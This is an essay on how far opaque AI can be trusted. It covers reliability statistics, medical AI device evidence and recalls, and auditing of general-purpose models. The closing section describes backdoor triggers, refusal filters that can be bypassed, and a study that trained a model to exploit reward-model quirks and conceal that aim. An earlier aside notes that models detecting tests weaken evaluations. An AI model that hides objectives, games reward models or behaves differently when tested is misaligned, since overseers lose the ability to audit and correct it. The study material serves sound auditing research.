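Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which combines the evidence with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

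t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. On this calculation, 2,700 clean hours give even odds of another 2,700.

For a given amount of testing, an observer can end up more confident in a system only if she was more confident in it beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone wants a system to have an even chance of lasting a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. She essentially has to believe that the system meets that target before the test begins.

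She might base that belief on the company's record, which is the kind of evidence that Durán and Jongsma recommend. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this too. If a company's method has produced n systems and all of them met the required standard, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to meet it with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier systems succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the eleventh will succeed at 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. That risk may be acceptable for a program that sorts scans by urgency, but not for a reactor's shutdown system. The estimate is also generous, because it assumes the new system is just like the previous ten.

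### 340,000 years

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a diagnostic program. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies day and night would cut this to 34 years, by which time the aircraft might well be obsolete. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, they calculate an average wait of more than a million years for the first failure.

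Engineers usually test a program until it fails, repair it and test it again. This improves the program, but more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A single fault like that hardly matters, but a program with 5,000 of them would fail about once a year, and repairing the one that caused the latest failure would make almost no difference.

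A repair can also introduce a new fault. To be sure it hasn't, the engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time, so they can't count the hours the old version ran without failure toward the new version's record.

Butler and Finelli concluded that without major changes in how engineers designed and verified life-critical software, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". That forecast has held up poorly for flying, which has become much safer since 1993 even though airliners now carry far more software. Their statistics are still right, since a system can be extremely reliable without anyone having been able to prove it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable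 the switches were because so many of them had been running for so long, but a new type of aircraft has no such record when it first carries passengers.

### Would looking inside help?

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid these absurdly long testing times by looking inside the software instead of treating it as a black box. An engineer who knows how the parts fit together could measure the reliability of each part and calculate the reliability of the whole. This method works well for hardware that wears out.

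Their example is a system with three versions of the same program, each written by a separate team. The system takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails on a given run is about

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one run per second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours. An engineer could establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version with a few weeks of testing and calculate the rest.

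But the arithmetic depends on failures being independent. If they aren't, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by collecting 27 versions of one program and running them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program gets an input wrong, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to get it wrong too. A hospital that has three AI programs vote on a scan should expect them to share failures for the same reason, since a faint tumour is harder for all three to detect.

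Engineers also can't easily check how independent the versions are. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. She might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would require testing the whole system as a black box again, for just as long as before.

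Mathematical proof avoids the waiting that testing requires. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance about small, well-understood programs, but that no programs with that assurance existed yet. Researchers have since proved the correctness of a compiler and a small operating-system kernel. Littlewood and Strigini's other objection still holds, which is that a proof shows that a program matches a formal description, and the description may leave out something important about the world. Leveson's finding that most software accidents come from flawed requirements suggests that this is the more serious problem.

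White-box access doesn't by itself supply the missing reliability figure, which should be awkward for critics of black boxes. But it can reveal faults that outside testing is likely to miss. Anyone who read the doubling box's code would notice the counter within minutes and know to try a 256th input, while the outside tester had 200 million successes and no reason to suspect a fault. Looking inside is much better for finding out that a system is unsafe, or where to test it, than for showing that it is safe.

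### Testing one thing and using another

The 3/n limit applies only if the trials resemble the system's actual use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Here is an invented example. A program misreads 2% of scans from new machines and 30% of scans from old ones. The hospital that tests it takes 95% of its scans on new machines, so the measured error rate is

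0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

Another hospital, which takes half its scans on old machines, buys the program on the strength of this result. Its error rate will be

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

Both hospitals use the same program, and the first measured the program's error rate correctly. More testing there would only have made the 3.4% estimate more precise.

A clean record can hide the same problem. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans without a mistake, which gives an upper limit of 0.03%. If only 20 of the patients were children, the upper limit for children is about 14%. And if a fault needs a condition that never occurred in the tests at all, such as an operator who can correct a prescription within eight seconds, the number of tests is irrelevant. (An AI model that can recognise when someone is testing it makes this worse, because then every test differs from normal use in at least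 one way that the model can detect.)

The tests may also be less independent than they look. Driving a self-driving car 1,000 miles on one sunny day is closer to one test than to 1,000. If 10,000 tests come in batches of 100 that always pass or fail together, they amount to 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%.

Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures cluster. One failure may corrupt the internal state and lead to others. Inputs that cause failures may also resemble each other and arrive together, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Salako and Zhao calculate how confident a cautious assessor could be if she doubted that the tests were independent, and find that in some situations a run with no failures should give her less confidence than a run with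 a few.

A test record with a few isolated failures can justify more confidence than a perfect one. A perfect record may mean that the system is very reliable, or that each result tends to repeat the previous one, so that a bad system that starts well keeps passing for a long time. Isolated failures, each followed by a success, are evidence against the second explanation. They also show that the tests can detect at least some faults.

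Salako and Zhao also warn that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may find testing futile, since even favourable results will eventually make her less sure that the system is reliable enough. The accuracy argument therefore needs more than a large number of tests. It also needs someone who knows enough about the system and where people will use it to explain why the tests are relevant.

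### Is a program like a drug?

London's comparison with aspirin and lithium assumes that a program can earn trust the way a drug does. In some respects it can't, though in others it may earn trust better than a drug.

A lithium tablet contains the same substance this year as in the trials that supported its use. But a company can change a program overnight, and the new version may have faults that the old one lacked. This is a reason to test each version, and a hospital could also refuse updates. A program that nobody changes is at least as stable as a drug, though its inputs may still change if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

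Drugs also tend to behave more smoothly than software. A slightly larger dose usually has a slightly larger effect, so doctors can often estimate the effect of a dose that falls between two they have tested. Littlewood and Strigini stress that engineers can't assume anything like this for software, where failures come from specific and unobvious combinations of events. An engineer can overload a bridge to show that it will safely bear normal traffic, but usually can't test a program in an equivalent way.

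A bigger difference is what the trials measure. A good drug trial assigns patients at random and records what happens to them. The Microsoft study recorded whether the system named the right disease in a simulation. Ghassemi and her colleagues asked for proof that patients' health improves, so the most impressive result for the accuracy argument doesn't yet meet that argument's own standard. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but has not given a start date. For now, hospitals have good evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose written cases but much weaker evidence that using it will help anyone.

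After a drug is approved, doctors can watch for side effects, though they miss many of them. A tumour that software misses is harder to notice. But researchers can retest software on past cases, which they can't do with a drug, and defenders of the Validation View could make more of this advantage. Once the true diagnosis is known, someone can run the program again on the stored scan, or run a new version on 50,000 old scans before any patient depends on it.

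Some critics reply that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows more than the success rate. She can find out the age and sex of the people in the trials and judge whether her patient resembles them. With an opaque program, she can't tell which facts about her patient affected the recommendation. This difference is real, but better reporting would remedy much of it. A company could publish error rates for each age group, hospital and scanner in its tests, even if nobody knew how the program worked.

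Holm's objection concerns choices that a doctor and patient make together. In an example he discusses, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it rates this treatment as more likely to succeed than the others. Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough to justify using an opaque system, but argues that shared decisions require more.

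He is clearly right that accuracy can't settle what she should do. That depends on what she values, and a ranking may favor a longer life over an easier one without disclosing it. It is less clear that she needs an explanation of the program's calculations. Most patients in her position would want to know their chances of survival with each treatment and how it would affect their lives. A validated program could provide those estimates while remaining a black box. If it only gives a ranking, its designers have left out information she needs, and a heat map wouldn't replace it.

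### Advice a doctor can argue with

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, make a more modest case for transparency. They concede that testers can establish whether a system is reliable and fair by comparing enough of its outputs with existing data. They ask how a transparent system can help doctors, and set aside what doctors owe to patients.

In their main example, a doctor plans to give a patient one treatment and an AI system recommends another. She looks at the reasons and finds that the patient's ethnicity counted towards the recommendation. She looks into it, learns that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In a different case, she might find that the system had given too much weight to the patient's ethnicity, and keep to her plan. Either way, she decides for a reason and may remember it when she sees the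 next patient.

If an equally accurate system were opaque, she could keep to her own plan, which is probably worse for the patient, or defer without knowing what was wrong with her judgement, which Lim and colleagues describe as a loss of integrity. The worry about integrity may be exaggerated, because doctors often give up a first impression when a blood test contradicts it and don't seem to feel alienated from their work. But opacity does limit what people can learn from a system. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which an AI model linked creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess the kidneys, with the outcome of a treatment for cardiac arrest. Researchers then developed a new score for choosing patients that included creatinine, which they couldn't have done with a bare prediction.

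In the experiments with heat maps and rationales, people rarely used the explanations to catch mistakes. Lim and colleagues can partly answer this objection to transparency, because they don't count most such explanations as transparent. They want a readable model or a faithful explanation. They compare a language model that writes justifications for another system's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does.

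They also cite experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance, though the results varied with the task and the type of explanation. One used mazes, so it supports Fok and Weld's theory about checkable explanations better than it supports transparency in general. The doctor in the example benefits because she can look up the genetic risk. If the system had shown her a weight of 0.0173 on an unnamed pattern in a scan, she would have had no way to check it.

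Lim and colleagues admit that sufficiently faithful explanations may be impossible for the most powerful models. They treat transparency as one benefit for hospitals to weigh against others, such as accuracy, which seems right. As a rough rule, if a readable model and an opaque one are about equally accurate, a hospital should follow Rudin and take the readable one, which its doctors can also learn from. Lim and colleagues mention an interpretable score for predicting risk in emergency patients that gives very good results. But if a gap as large as the one in the Microsoft study held up in real hospitals, the educational value of transparency would be a poor reason to accept so many more wrong diagnoses.

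### How much testing is enough

The accuracy argument and the software engineers' pessimism conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different failure rates. London discusses programs that are wrong several times in a hundred, while Butler and Finelli discuss systems that must not fail once in a billion hours. The table applies the 3/n rule to a program that reads 1,000 patients' scans a day.

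| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 after one failure, a tester needs about 4,700 trials in total instead of 3,000.

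Ordinary diagnosis belongs near the top of the table. Nobody expects a program that reads scans to be perfect, so testers only have to measure how often it is wrong. If it is right about 95% of the time, a random sample of 460 patients with known diagnoses will measure this to within 2 percentage points. The people who would otherwise read the scans make mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery, arguing that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. Testing a diagnostic program from the outside can be enough if the tests include the patients and equipment it will be used with, and if someone repeats them after every significant change.

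According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines from Britain's nuclear regulators did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim at that limit, and a test rig that simulated one emergency a minute could complete them in three weeks. A plant that must have a lower risk needs separate safety equipment as well. One in 10,000 seems a sensible rough limit for other fields too, though the limit should depend on how many people a system will affect. A program used on 10 million patients a year that seriously harms one in 10,000 would harm 1,000 people a year.

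A lethal overdose from a radiotherapy machine has to be much rarer than a misread scan. Suppose hospitals would accept one lethal overdose per million treatments. If the eleven Therac-25s had each treated 30 patients a day, 250 days a year, they would have had to run the same software for 36 years without an accident to show that they met this standard.

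## What has happened with AI medical devices in hospitals?

A hospital can judge an opaque program by its results only if somebody has measured them on suitable patients. For most AI devices on sale in the United States, there is little public evidence that anyone has done this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

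| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial of a patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

In a prospective trial, researchers plan the study first and then follow patients, rather than analysing old records. By the paper's own breakdown, four of the 34 trials were actually retrospective. A patient-centred outcome is one that matters directly to the patient, such as death, a stroke or a return to hospital. Most of the trials assessed diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure of health. Radiology had 1,059 devices and only three linked trials.

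The paper's title is stronger than its method can support. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary page for each device. A company submits its summary when it applies, so this search could easily miss a trial that began later. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised through 2023, and 53 of them had at least some prospective data. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 34 in a list twice as long. The true number of tested devices is therefore probably higher than 34, but even 53 is less than 8% of 691.

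### Clearance by comparison

Nearly all of these devices reached the market through a US regulatory route called 510(k). The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate, and doesn't have to run a new trial on patients. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, so a device can be several comparisons away from any clinical evidence. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often cite predicates that had no AI (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

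An AI device cleared without a formal trial may still have been tested. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of the devices it covers had a retrospective clinical test, 8.6% had a formal trial, and 22.8% had no clinical testing. For a program that reads scans, stored images with known diagnoses can be a fair test of accuracy.

A hospital needs to know whose scans a program was tested on, but only 31 of the 691 summaries in the benefit-risk study described the patients' demographic characteristics. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. A doctor who wants to know whether a program works on children often can't find out. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better data that they haven't published, in which case the companies are withholding test results as well as details of the software.

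The FDA can ask for more information about a device than the public sees. It had a team of about 40 scientists, some of whom tried to "break" the AI models in devices under review. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards.

### Recalls in the first year

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, and one fault can produce several entries, so these weren't 182 separate failures.

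Companies began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This shows that recalls of AI devices came earlier, but not that they were more common, although Reuters described it as twice the recall rate.

Part of the difference may also be due to how new the devices were. If the FDA cleared a program in January 2024 and the study ended that November, the study could only find recalls from the program's first year. Lee and colleagues also calculated the time to first recall using a method that accounts for short follow-up, and found that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. About two-fifths of the five-year total fell in the first year, so recalls do seem to cluster early.

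Lee and colleagues say the 510(k) process may overlook early failures because it doesn't require prospective testing on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, year and specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch quickly.

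Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't confirm either. A company that skips clinical testing may also write worse software, in which case requiring a trial would only partly solve the problem. Large public companies may also sell more units, giving more users a chance to notice a fault.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren and Caiani (2026) also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. RAPS (2025), an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported on a study with different totals, in which 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers from Lee and colleagues.

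### The TruDi reports

Sinus surgeons work very close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it. The TruDi Navigation System shows them on a screen where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. Its suction instruments have an electromagnetic sensor in the tip and a stated accuracy of 2 millimetres, according to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. In 2021, the manufacturer Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

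The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events from the years after AI was added to the device. These reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, and both sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries.

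Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. It adds, correctly, that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The reports can't establish whether the AI caused any of the injuries.

TruDi's recall history includes some other possible causes. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle* describes a calibration fault from 2019, before the AI was added. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments*, the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), RegDataLab (2024) and RegDataLab (2025) cover four later recalls.

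| Recall began | Parts affected | Stated problem |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Three lots of suction instruments | Bad calibration, so the screen showed the tip's orientation wrongly |
| November 2021 | 1,543 suction instruments | Bad calibration, so the position might be less accurate than specified |
| September 2023 | Curettes (scraping tools) used with one software version | The screen showed the tip in the wrong place after a software design change |
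| July 2024 | 265 suction instruments | Bad calibration, so the screen might show the tip in the wrong place |
| October 2025 | 1,198 adapters | With certain trackers, the position might be less accurate than specified |

None of these notices mentions AI, but each describes a fault that could mislead a surgeon about an instrument's position. The 2021 recall began a month after Acclarent promoted the AI features, so comparing reports from before and after that date can't separate the effects of the new software from those of the badly calibrated instruments. The recalls don't explain the two strokes, because both lawsuits concern operations in which a surgeon opens the sinus with a small balloon, and the notices cover other tools.

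### Finding the fault

Suppose a screen shows an instrument well clear of the carotid artery when its tip is actually touching the artery wall. To find out why, an investigator would need the patient's scan and a record of how the system lined it up with the patient's head. She would also need the raw sensor readings, the model's output, and a recording of the screen, all with times, plus the software version and the instrument's serial number. With these she could separate four explanations:

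| Fault | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|
| Sensor or calibration | The same instrument, held against a known point, gives the wrong position |
| AI model | The position was right, but the model marked the artery or the path in the wrong place on the scan |
| Display | The position and the model's output were both right, but the screen showed something else |
| Surgeon | The screen showed the danger correctly, and the surgeon went ahead |

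More than one of these explanations can be true, and the scan might also have been badly lined up with the head. But with only a brief report that the system was inaccurate, we can't tell the first three apart.

An investigator could identify a model error without understanding the neural network, because an anatomist would only have to compare the model's markings with the scan. The network's complexity becomes a problem afterwards, when the company has to work out why the model made the mistake and whether it will happen again. Secrecy and missing records can stop an investigation much earlier.

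According to Justice Walker's opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), one of the stroke patients asked a court to let her question Acclarent before she filed a lawsuit because she didn't know whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the device. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, and that the monitoring company had indicated that everything on its side seemed to be working.

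The trial court granted her request, but in June 2024 the appeals court reversed the order because she hadn't shown that the benefit of questioning the company early outweighed the burden on it. She could still seek the same evidence by suing, which she later did. She had told the court that such cases are expensive and that she didn't want to bring one without good cause, but the reversal meant she had to sue to find out whether she had grounds to.

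The same surgeon performed both operations. He had worked as a consultant for Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 through 2024. According to claims in one lawsuit, he warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI, and Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether he gave the warning, and a protective order kept reporters from seeing the material filed to support the claims.

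Both cases were still open in February 2026. That month, Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had told both sides in an AI surgery case to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves. The article's description fits the second TruDi lawsuit, which is in that court.

### Sixteen missed heartbeats, or one

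Medtronic makes heart monitors that doctors implant under the skin and that use AI to filter out false alerts. The FDA received at least 16 reports that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It blamed some of the others on data display problems, and it had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents.

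Medtronic may well be right. It has the recordings, and a doctor who can't find an event on a screen might reasonably assume that the monitor missed it. But the company declined to explain fully what happened in each case, so outsiders have only its word against 16 unconfirmed complaints. Medtronic also warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms.

### What one hospital found out about Epic's sepsis model

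Outsiders had much more success with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered the model as part of its software and kept the details proprietary. The model did not go through FDA clearance, so it isn't one of the 1,357 devices.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. More than half of US hospitals had deployed the model. The researchers measured how well it ranked patients with sepsis above those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all patients.

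These figures fit the 88% false-alert rate that Sánchez cites. Together they imply that among 1,000 patients, the model would raise an alert for 180, about 22 of whom had sepsis, and would miss about 44 others with sepsis.

The Michigan researchers were able to evaluate the model without seeing inside it, by comparing its scores with patients' records. This supports the view that good testing can substitute for understanding how a model works, but it also shows that testing can come late. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, and any large one with the same kind of records could have made the comparison. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This could make the model more accurate at each hospital, but it also makes one hospital's test results less useful for predicting how the model will perform at another.

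### What the reports leave out

Nobody can calculate the rate of problems per use from the FDA's adverse-event database, because it doesn't record how often a device is used. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year for the three years before it had AI and in 10,000 a year for the four years afterwards. The eight reports from the first period and the 100 from the second would both work out to about one per 400 operations. If use had only doubled, the later rate would be nearly five times the earlier one. Publicity about recalls and lawsuits could also have prompted people to report problems they would once have ignored.

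Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others probably had nothing to do with AI, but they can't all be dismissed, since a user who sees a wrong result may not know what produced it. The FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

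*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, about a third lacked its date, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional. Each of these details was missing more often than in reports on medical devices generally. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither indicated that the device was responsible.

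The FDA's form also has a category for malfunctions, which was designed for hardware. Babic and colleagues point out that a program's poor performance on a new group of patients doesn't fit the usual idea of a malfunction. No single result would necessarily look wrong, and someone would have to compare many results to notice the problem.

Under-reporting was already severe in the Therac-25's day, and it probably affects some kinds of AI much more than others. Radiology programs make up more than three-quarters of authorised AI devices, yet 594 of the 943 reports concerned two other products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor. Babic and colleagues caution that these products may not be worse than others, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The products' errors may also be easier to notice, because someone who doubts a blood-sugar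 reading can take another a minute later, but nobody can check for a missed tumour that way.

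## How far can anyone check a general-purpose AI model?

TruDi and Epic's sepsis model each had a narrow job, so investigators at least knew what a right answer would look like. A general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may draft a contract for one customer and run commands on a server for another, so nobody can write down everything it ought to do. Few people outside the company that made it can examine anything except its answers.

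### Who sees what

A user sees her prompt and the model's answer. She may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though companies often show only a summary of it.

An outside auditor may see little more than a model's replies. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such groups have often had to rely on sending questions and reading the replies.

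The developer holds the model's weights and can record its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, but it can't fully interpret either. It also knows things that nobody could learn from the weights alone, such as what its own tests found and where the training data came from. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data for two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, its partners and its users.

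### Are questions and answers enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. One reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off, and the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10²⁰ such sequences, so an auditor who tried a million a second would need about 3 million years to try them all.

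Black-box access also prevents an auditor from telling which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocked the model's answer. The auditor sees the same refusal either way, but in the second case anyone who gets around the filter can obtain the instructions. A developer who knows what the auditors will ask can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

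Casper and colleagues sort the alternatives into levels, which the table summarizes.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any query | Standard tests, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attempts guided by those probabilities |
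| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Attacks that use gradients, study of the internals, further training |
| White-box | Everything in the model | The same, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, reviewing the developer's methods, choosing better tests |

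Gradients make the search for bad behaviour much faster. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect a score, such as the probability of a forbidden answer. An auditor who could see the score s but not the internals would have to estimate the effect of each input number xᵢ separately:

effect of xᵢ ≈ (s after a small change in xᵢ − s before) / size of the change

For an input of 10,000 numbers, this takes 10,001 queries. With white-box access, one backward pass through the network gives all 10,000 effects and takes about as much computation as a few queries. Most black-box auditors see only text and no score, which makes the task even harder.

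Further training, known as fine-tuning, lets an auditor look for abilities that a model has but doesn't normally display. If a little extra training turns a model that refuses to write computer viruses into one that writes them well, the ability was probably there already. The last row of the table is separate because it covers the training data and the developer's records, which even a complete copy of the model's weights doesn't contain.

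By contrast, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get, and they think it has advantages over the alternatives. The company doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data. The same audit works on different kinds of model and still works when the developer changes the training method. It takes few enough resources to repeat continually, and auditors can run it before release and test situations that haven't happened yet. Above all, an audit shows conclusively that the system can give a particular answer, whereas a suspicious document or an odd pattern in the weights may have no effect on what the system does.

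According to Cen and Alur, how much more access auditors need depends on what they have to prove. They compare an audit to a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. For example, an auditor might give a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and find that in 100 pairs where the program prefers one applicant, it picks the man 52 times. A fair program would pick the man at least that often in 38% of such tests, so this program passes if the law presumes that it is fair. But the result is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. If the company had to prove that the true rate was within five percentage points of 50%, the program would fail on the same result.

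Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need further information. Casper and colleagues don't want auditors to stop querying models. The two teams differ mostly because they have different audits in mind. A few thousand well-chosen queries may be enough for the yearly bias audit that New York City requires of automated hiring tools, but they are much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor.

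The trade-secret argument for limiting access also seems weaker than it first appears, because auditors with de facto white-box access run their analyses on the developer's computers and can't take the model away. Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality, which auditors in other industries already accept.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model at Anthropic to have a secret aim. They asked four teams, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model.

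The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on fake documents describing them. They then trained it further, rewarding it for exploiting most of the quirks. It began to exploit the rest too, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

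Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed.

The successful teams combined several methods. They looked for odd behaviour, searched the training data and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

Each d is a pattern, or "feature", and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the a's are zero at any moment, so an investigator has only a few features to interpret. She can search for features that seem to concern flattery or deception, look up the training documents that activate them most strongly, and in this case find the fake articles about reward models.

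This result appears to support Casper and colleagues, but only narrowly. Only one team had black-box access, so bad luck or less skill could explain its failure. The other three teams had both white-box and outside-the-box access, so the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the quirks the model exploited. A model that picked up a bad aim by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

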